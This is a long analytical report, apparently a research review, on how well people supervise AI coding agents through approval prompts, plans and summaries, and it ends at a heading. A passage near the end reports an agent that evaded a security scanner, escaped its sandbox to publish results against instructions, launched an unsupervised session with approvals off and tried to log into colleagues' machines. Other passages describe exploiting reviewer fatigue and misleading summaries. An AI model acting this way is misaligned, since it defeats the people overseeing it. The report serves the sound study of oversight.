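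The testers' job was probably harder because the dangerous command was rare, and a study with many more bad actions found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which (39%) went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

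People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% for people who wrote rules. These rates are estimated from Yan's counts. The rule-writers set 140 rules, four each, so there were 35 of them and they faced 245 overreaching actions in total, of which 148 went ahead. The rate for people who approved each action was calculated by adding the 20.1-percentage-point difference between the groups to the rule-writers' rate.

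That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, even though Yan's participants knew less about software. One possible reason is that harmful actions were more common in Yan's study. Someone who has already refused two or three bad actions has good reason to look hard at the next one, while Anthropic's testers may have seen only harmless commands before the dangerous one. Yan's participants had also just judged two examples of each kind of action, read descriptions in everyday language, and had only 18 decisions to make, all of which may also have helped.

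Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect. OpenAI found about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate a supervisor could go months without seeing anything that deserved a refusal. Even in Yan's study, many people approved actions they had never asked for. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a person approved them.

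Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, and it chose which commands to report and which comparison to make, although using a vendor to record the answers reduces the risk of biased counting. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and its claim about human reviewers would benefit from independent confirmation too.

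Some of these weaknesses would raise the measured catch rate and others would lower it, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the rate for any particular user. The result is much better evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command most of the time, even when they know they are being evaluated.

### What approval rates can't show

Anthropic says a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

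But if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the other 999. That 99.9% approval rate is higher than the rate Anthropic finds worrying.

If one of 1,000 prompts is for a harmful command, a user who approves 97% of them refuses at least 29 harmless commands, perhaps because the user preferred another approach or wanted to give the agent more instructions first. The thirtieth refusal may or may not be for the harmful command, so the user's catch rate could be either 100% or zero. An approval rate of 97% proves that harmful commands are getting through only if more than 3% of prompts are harmful. In Yan's study, where 39% of the actions were overreach, it would have meant that users approved nearly all of the overreach.

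The rise in the approval rate from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half in less than five months. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or newer models may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal. The mix of prompts may also have changed as people wrote rules that let some commands run without approval, and some of the users who refused most often may have switched to another mode. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

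The survey by Salerno and colleagues offers more direct evidence of inattention, though it relies on self-reports. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a series of similar requests. Another said that on a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

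People may also look at only part of a request. In the survey, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Someone who checks only the file name may catch an edit to the wrong file but miss a command that does something unexpected to the right one.

But most of the practitioners said their attention depends on the request. They said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). Many also said they would never grant an agent certain kinds of access, such as access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root access, which gives full control of a machine (56.1%).

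The vigilance that practitioners reported in Salerno and colleagues' survey is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown. The practitioners may overestimate their vigilance, since someone who misses a dangerous request usually doesn't know it. They may also be more careful than the people in the experiment, because their own work is at stake. Researchers would have to plant dangerous-looking prompts in people's everyday projects to find out, because a survey can't show which explanation is right. The survey's sample may also not be typical, since the respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

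Their interviews do show why a developer shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants. Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times may trust the agent, or may be tired or short of time. Software that learned from those clicks to approve the next request automatically could make a permanent rule out of approvals the user gave only because they were tired or rushed.

### Prompts that nobody sees

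People can't catch harmful actions they are never asked to approve, and many Claude Code users have chosen to skip some approval prompts. By June 2026, most of the rules they had written to skip prompts for shell commands were very broad. About 5% of active command-line users allowed every command, and another 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter. These two groups made up nearly all of the 49.5% who had written any such rule, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week.

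Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had, at least once, either turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second choice can matter much less than the first, since a user who stops prompts for a command that lists files gives up almost no supervision.

The quarter of interactive sessions that start with permissions bypassed matter most, because nobody in them will see a prompt. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, even people who caught every harmful action in the other sessions would stop no more than 75% of the total. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, people would stop about 10%, and the broad rules would reduce that further.

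Skipping the prompts can be reasonable for someone who runs an agent in a disposable sandbox with no passwords or customer data inside. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave blanket approval for most work but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. Anthropic's figures don't show how many users had such protection. The company says that many users wrote their broad rules for convenience, and one interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool that is supposed to make the work faster.

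These settings also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that still appear and leaves out sessions in which users approved everything in advance. Counting the actions in those sessions as approvals would make the rate even higher.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Because nothing was at stake in the experiment, Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

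In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

This evidence comes from real work with real consequences, but the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. In an invented example, each mode has the same number of sessions and 63 serious accidents, and the safety systems flag every accident. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions could well attract more flags for minor matters, since the agent works for longer without interruption. The bias could also favor manual mode. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many sessions each mode had and how many were flagged.

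Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes work themselves would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode. An accident in that work was more likely to reach severity 7, which could make manual approval look worse in the comparison.

Anthropic also doesn't say how the grading model treated actions that users knowingly approved but didn't explicitly ask for. For example, a user may read a prompt to delete old records from a live database, decide that it's a good idea and approve it. If the grading model counted such approvals as unrequested harm, it would have counted some informed decisions against manual mode.

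Finally, some of the harm in manual approval mode may have come from commands that no one saw, because users' rules for skipping prompts apply in that mode too. In those cases, the fault lay with the settings, not the user's attention. This hardly matters to an operator choosing between the two modes as people really use them, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know how well people judge the prompts they read.

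### Confident reviewers and missed defects

People who supervise agents may get little warning that they are doing it badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this in people reviewing finished code, who have more time and information than an approval prompt provides. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks.

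The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They submitted each task when they were satisfied, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. Their success varied greatly from task to task, but their confidence varied little.

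| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
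| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5, so asking a supervisor "Are you sure?" would have revealed very little.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code. Such checks fail in the billing task, for example, because tests with an ordinary charge and with a cancelled one both give the right total. To expose the defect, someone has to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance isn't zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they looked at the evidence and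 didn't realise what it meant.

Activity was not a reliable sign of careful review, so an employer who judged supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes might reward the wrong people. Participants who fixed a defect spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with about 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though part of that difference may be the time spent repairing the defect.

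Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The 39% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because these defects were ordinary bugs, not unauthorised or destructive actions, and participants had several minutes and a set of tools to find them. Like Anthropic's experiment, the study is weakened by its low stakes. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and expected to check more in serious work. Still, checks that pass and approval prompts that look familiar may mislead people in much the same way, because both give a busy person a reason to stop looking.

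Participants improved after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round they chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked the later tasks more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain.

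People who approve an agent's commands at work rarely learn whether they were right to, since work continues after both a harmless command and an undetected mistake. An operator could plant dangerous-looking prompts that can't run, as Anthropic's study did, and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they had approved. The operator could then also measure how often its own staff catch such prompts on its own systems, which it can't learn from an approval rate.

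## Does supervision weaken as tasks grow longer and agents more autonomous?

The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is an average over sessions of different lengths. Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people behave the same way at work, they supervise worst on long tasks, where an agent has the most chances to do harm.

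Supervision of a long task can fail for reasons other than fatigue. Users give agents more freedom as they get used to them, and a series of steps can do harm even if each one looks acceptable. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help someone who has turned off approval prompts, or someone who reads every prompt but can't tell what the steps will do together.

### What happens after 50 prompts

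Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The comparison is fair only if testers were randomly assigned to see the command early or late. Anthropic says the swap happened "partway through each session" but doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position at random.

Even placing the dangerous command at random within each session wouldn't fully solve the problem, because only testers who answered many prompts could get it late. Someone who approves everything within a second answers more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. To rule this out, the vendor would have had to decide in advance at which prompt each tester would get the command and make sure that everyone reached it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or how long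 they took to answer 50 prompts.

The late commands do not seem to have been harder to recognise. Auto mode's reviewer judged the same commands, and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

A browser game provides a second, rougher source of evidence on the same question. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's developer, analyses more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. It groups the runs by how many commands the player completed, so that fast players are compared with other fast players. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end.

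But the average run had only about ten decisions, hardly enough to cause fatigue. The developer suggests that players may have rushed to fit in more commands before time ran out. The game is better evidence that people make more mistakes when they hurry than that they make more when they are tired.

### From radar screens to approval prompts

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the Second World War, and they call the fall in detections over time the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements, in sessions that lasted more than two hours according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on effective attention from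 his experiments.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on how attention declines during prolonged monitoring. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly. A message telling users to "review carefully" is therefore unlikely to help someone much on their sixtieth prompt.

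A catch rate can fall for at least two reasons, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain with signal detection theory in *Beyond detection rate*. If people become less able to tell a target from the background (lower sensitivity), they also raise more false alarms. If they start to want more evidence before they respond (a stricter criterion), they raise fewer false alarms. For an approval prompt, a false alarm means refusing a harmless command.

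Sensitivity has a simple formula:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

H is the catch rate, F is the false-positive rate, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on, as people do in ordinary use of Claude Code. With a catch rate of 17%, d′ would be about 0.93. If they later caught 5% of dangerous commands and still refused 3% of harmless ones, d′ would fall to about 0.24, meaning they could barely tell the two apart. But if they later refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, d′ would still be about 0.93, meaning they could tell the difference as well as before but had become more reluctant to click "no".

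Anthropic hasn't published the false-positive rates that would show which happened. Measuring them would take many prompts because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht warn, the two causes become indistinguishable when false alarms start close to zero.

Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute over the same question that began in 1963 and has never fully ended. Some experiments found a loss of sensitivity, and others found only a shift in the criterion. They also discuss a third possibility, that people stop looking. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading fits this third case, because they haven't lost any ability or weighed any evidence.

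Different causes call for different responses. Rest should help people who can no longer concentrate, but people who have learned that refusing is almost never right may need to see more commands that deserve refusal. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at rows of six disks and reported when one was larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%, and people made more correct reports and more false ones when the share was higher.

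Approval prompts also differ from radar because they require routine responses, which may make the decline faster. A radar operator does nothing until a target appears, while a user clicks "approve" repeatedly and must break the habit when a dangerous command comes up. This is closer to a laboratory task in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Skinner and Giesbrecht report that performance on such tasks can drop within about eight minutes, and that researchers attribute failures on them partly to the difficulty of holding back a habitual response. Mackworth's half-hour may therefore be too long an estimate for someone answering prompts.

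Supervisors can also lose track of the work without being tired. Mitchell and colleagues apply the "out-of-the-loop" problem, which Endsley and Kiris studied in the 1990s, to AI agents. People who stop doing a task and start watching a machine do it lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. A user who hasn't followed the last 50 steps may understand the next command but not know that the database it names is the live one. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency gives one reason people stop following: they check a system less when it has been reliable.

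Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this in their programming study. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when the agent did one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, the difference suggests that seeing an agent fail may not keep people alert for long. If so, people may be less alert when they supervise an agent that rarely fails.

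### What a falling catch rate does to the risk

The effect of a tired reviewer on the risk of harm is smaller than one might expect, at least for a reviewer like Anthropic's testers. If a person reviews every action, and N, p and c mean the same as in the earlier formula, the chance that at least one harmful action goes through is

**1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ᴺ**

The table assumes an invented rate of one harmful action in 1,000. This is probably much too high for a current model, since OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior on about one *task* in 1,600. The third column of percentages uses the testers' decline, simplified to a single drop from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts.

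| Actions, all reviewed | No reviewer | 13.6% caught throughout | 17% caught in the first 50, then 5% | 89% caught throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 57.9% | 61.1% | 10.4% |

Over 200 actions, the risk is 16.8% if the catch rate falls, compared with 15.9% if it stays constant. The difference is small because the reviewer caught little to begin with.

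Fatigue increases the risk far more when the reviewer is a careful one, the kind an organisation would want supervising its riskiest work. Someone who catches 90% of harmful actions throughout lets at least one through in about 2% of 200-action runs. If that person's catch rate falls in the same proportion as the testers' did, to about 26% after the first 50 prompts, the risk rises to about 11%.

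Longer tasks carry more risk even when the reviewer's attention doesn't decline, so automated reviewers have this problem too. If a reviewer consistently catches 89% of harmful actions, lengthening a task from 200 actions to 1,000 raises the risk that at least one gets through from 2.2% to 10.4%.

If the decline comes from the number of prompts, showing people fewer of them could make supervision more effective. At the testers' rates, a person who reviews all 200 actions catches an average of 8% of the harmful ones. If the harness showed that person only 50 actions, the catch rate would stay at 17%, and the person would catch more harmful actions overall as long as those 50 included more than about 47% of all the harmful ones. Sandboxes already do something like this. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 7.2% of actions left the sandbox, and at that rate a user would reach the fiftieth prompt only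 after about 700 actions.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of 125 agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the 64% of actions that a model scored as riskiest let 42% of the dangerous actions through.

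Turan also found that an attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 of them were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't establish how many prompts a real person can handle. It shows that more review can be less safe if attention declines roughly as he supposed. Anthropic's two percentages are consistent with that, but two data points are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

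### Handing over more with experience

Fatigue can set in within an hour, while users' supervision habits also change over months. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

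In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still supervise agents, but they now watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, though limited. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, and they can only interrupt if they look at the work at least some of the time.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic itself gives. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however they are supervised. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users started with approval prompts whether or not they wanted them. The heaviest users may also differ from other users. The data on auto-approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

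Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and a turn can contain one action or a hundred. Interruptions per turn can therefore rise while supervision of each action falls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If the new users in the February study resembled those novices and the experienced users resembled the experts, interruptions fell with experience from one per 100 actions to about 0.75. This comparison is rough because the later study rates how well people know the task, not how long they have used the tool.

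Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of them, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A user who interrupts is clearly present, but might still not recognise a dangerous command in time.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Anthropic had Claude classify individual tool calls from customers who build their own agents. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures may be too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But they exclude any later review by customers, which Anthropic can't see.

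Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Both explanations could be true even if no one was watching closely. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible, which is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those had a person involved.

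People may also intervene less because they have less to correct. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The same ambiguity affects the best data on individual reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes that need approval before they join a project) from coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. As reviewers gained experience, their average number of comments on the code also fell, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

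Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who were merely learning to trust good code would have kept inspecting it just as thoroughly. But reviewers usually comment when they find a problem, so better code would also get fewer comments. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and all four agents they compared received updates during the period. They found that approval of human code fell in the same projects, which makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. That finding is consistent with both habituation to agents and improvement in the agents' work.

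It's also unclear how far these findings apply to approval prompts. The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful with its requests to act.

### Longer runs and several agents at once

Most stretches of agent work are still short, but the longest ones grew quickly. In Anthropic's February study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

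Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much there is to supervise, because a faster model does more in a minute. In the later study, Anthropic counted actions across about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt set off an average of about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. Claude also wrote about 2,400 words per turn, which would take around ten minutes to read at a normal pace. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user kept control of the details.

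A typical session had about four turns, or roughly 40 actions (first row of the table above). The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People are least likely to be watching those runs, so the averages probably understate how much agents do between human checks.

Running several agents at once makes the problem worse, but turn length doesn't reflect this. An agent can start and direct other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its job. Anthropic points out that subagents make turns shorter because more work happens at the same time. A ten-minute turn with five subagents may contain as many actions as a 50-minute turn without them.

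*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can review, and argues that the load compounds with the number of agents. The paper does not measure this, but arithmetic supports part of the claim. If each agent raises a prompt every two minutes, a user with one agent reaches the fiftieth prompt after 100 minutes, while a user with five reaches it after 20.

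That user also has to remember five sets of instructions and which one applies to each prompt. The agents may fail to pass on information that other agents need, a weakness of multi-agent systems that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A supervisor who checks each agent's actions separately could miss this failure, because it involves something one agent didn't tell another.

### Harmless steps that add up

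Many people miss a danger even when seeing it requires connecting only two steps. In the browser game, the command that players missed most often, approving it 64.7% of the time, ran one of the project's scripts by name. The name looked harmless, but the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. scalex.dev reports that players missed 52.5% of the three threats of this kind, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. All the information players needed was on the screen, though the time limit must have discouraged them from reading it.

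When an agent runs for days, the step a supervisor needs to check may be thousands of lines back. OpenAI had this problem with a long-running model it described in July 2026, which got past a security scanner by disguising what the scanner had blocked.

In another case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

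The submission would have looked ordinary to a person answering prompts, since it was what the contest asked for. Only someone who remembered the instruction about Slack would have had a reason to refuse. The hour of attempts to get around the sandbox was a much clearer warning, but each failed attempt on its own could have looked like routine troubleshooting. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several used its method in their own entries.

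Memory was part of the problem, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A model may therefore stop following a limit that the user set at the start. OpenAI says that training the model to remember instructions better kept it aligned through longer runs, but gives no figures.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added the monitor that follows a whole run. It tested the new safeguards by replaying only known failures, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. Replayed runs also don't always go wrong in the same way as the originals, because the model's behavior varies and OpenAI couldn't recreate each situation exactly.

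In one of the misses that OpenAI judged low in severity, the model unnecessarily started a second Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. In another, it looked for a missing resource by logging in, without good reason, to its user's other machines and trying to log in to colleagues' machines. The second Codex session may have done no harm, but it shows how a supervised agent can start an unsupervised one without anyone's agreement.

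OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. When the monitor halts a run, the user has to decide whether it was a false alarm. The user may be rested and has only one decision to make, but may not have looked at the work for hours or days, and would then have to reconstruct what the agent was doing to judge well.

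## Which ways of presenting an agent's work help people supervise it?

A user who returns to an agent after hours or days has to judge its work from whatever the harness displays, such as a log of commands, a summary or a list of changed files. People respond differently to different displays. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. Most of the rejected plans probably contained nothing dangerous, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are better at detecting danger in plans. If they were, developers could improve supervision by asking users to approve more plans.

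### Why people reject plans

A user may reject a reasonable plan because it changes more files than they want or leaves out a feature. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, describes how they revise plans to steer the agent towards solutions they like and away from problems they foresee.

The rates also suggest that users reject most of these plans because they prefer a different approach, rather than because the plans are dangerous. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior on about one task in 1,600. Even if Claude's plans were dangerous 100 times as often as that, only about 6% of them would be dangerous, so users must have rejected most of the 39% for other reasons. Users choose plan mode themselves, often because they want a say in the approach. Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption because the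 agent hasn't done the work yet, while refusing a command can stall a task halfway.

A user who corrects a plan for any reason can still prevent an accident. But to measure how well people detect danger in plans, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in some of them, as Anthropic's vendor did with approval prompts. Anthropic doesn't report testing plans this way.

A plan also can't include choices that come up only after work begins. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the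 agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent decided to estimate the price after the user had approved the plan, so reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### What the supervisor sees and decides

One alternative to approving raw commands is to review the agent's plan. The table shows how six designs would work for the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches".

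| Design | What the supervisor would see | What they decide | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command | The command that deletes the branches | Whether it may run | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Plan | "Delete branches untouched since spring, local and remote" | Whether the approach is right | Users reject 39%; detection of danger not measured |
| Summary with evidence | Each requirement, marked as met or not, with links to the log | Whether the finished work is right | Errors found faster and with more confidence, but no more of them found |
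| Policy written in advance | "Deleting something: allow, ask or never" | What the agent may do in future | Less overreach blocked than by approving each action |
| Preview of effects | A list of the branches that would disappear | Whether the result is acceptable | None; a script gave the approvals |
| Undo | A list of the branches that have disappeared | Whether to restore them | None; a script gave the approvals |

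None of the alternatives has clearly helped people catch more harmful actions. The reasons differ between designs, and some designs are more promising than others.

### Summaries with evidence

A full log contains the most information, but few people want to read one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it because it was too long. One said following it closely turned him from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

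Magentic-UI adds short summaries between the steps of its log, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people still missed small errors with large effects. One participant who ordered food through the agent read in the log that three items were in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The researchers therefore designed three replacements and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wasn't bringing guests. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

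Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgements), 52% with the citation summary (12 of 23) and 65% with the specification (15 of 23). This is the study's best evidence that a display can improve detection, but it is weak because the numbers are small and each design was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants also took longer with the specification, at 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the other two.

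The flowchart may have done poorly because it shows which steps the agent took but not how it carried them out. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out badly. A supervisor who reads "searched the official site, compared prices, calculated savings" has little reason to suspect that the agent guessed one of the prices.

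For the final study, the researchers linked the specification to the full log, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four tasks with Magentic-UI's ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The table gives each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

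| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small rise in accuracy seems to have come entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

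The study had too few participants to rule out either a useful improvement or a harmful effect. The time saving may also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The rise in confidence after a mistake is the most worrying result, because a supervisor who feels sure has little reason to check again.

How the researchers built the interface may have contributed to that false confidence. They wrote its annotations by hand, based on the agent's account of its work, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark beside it. A product that generated its summaries from an agent's claims would have the same weakness. The interface might have done better if the check marks had been based on something other than the agent's account. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference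 between the two interfaces.

Attackers could also exploit people's trust in summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show harmless-looking summaries to reviewers who tend to accept what an automated system presents. In such an attack, a supervisor who reads only the summary would have less protection than one who sees the raw command.

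Showing more on the screen can make an agent harder to supervise. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised browser agents on pages with manipulative features, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped, but participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. They became less aware of the manipulation and found the work more demanding. Several commercial agents use the same layout.

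### Pointing out choices the user never saw

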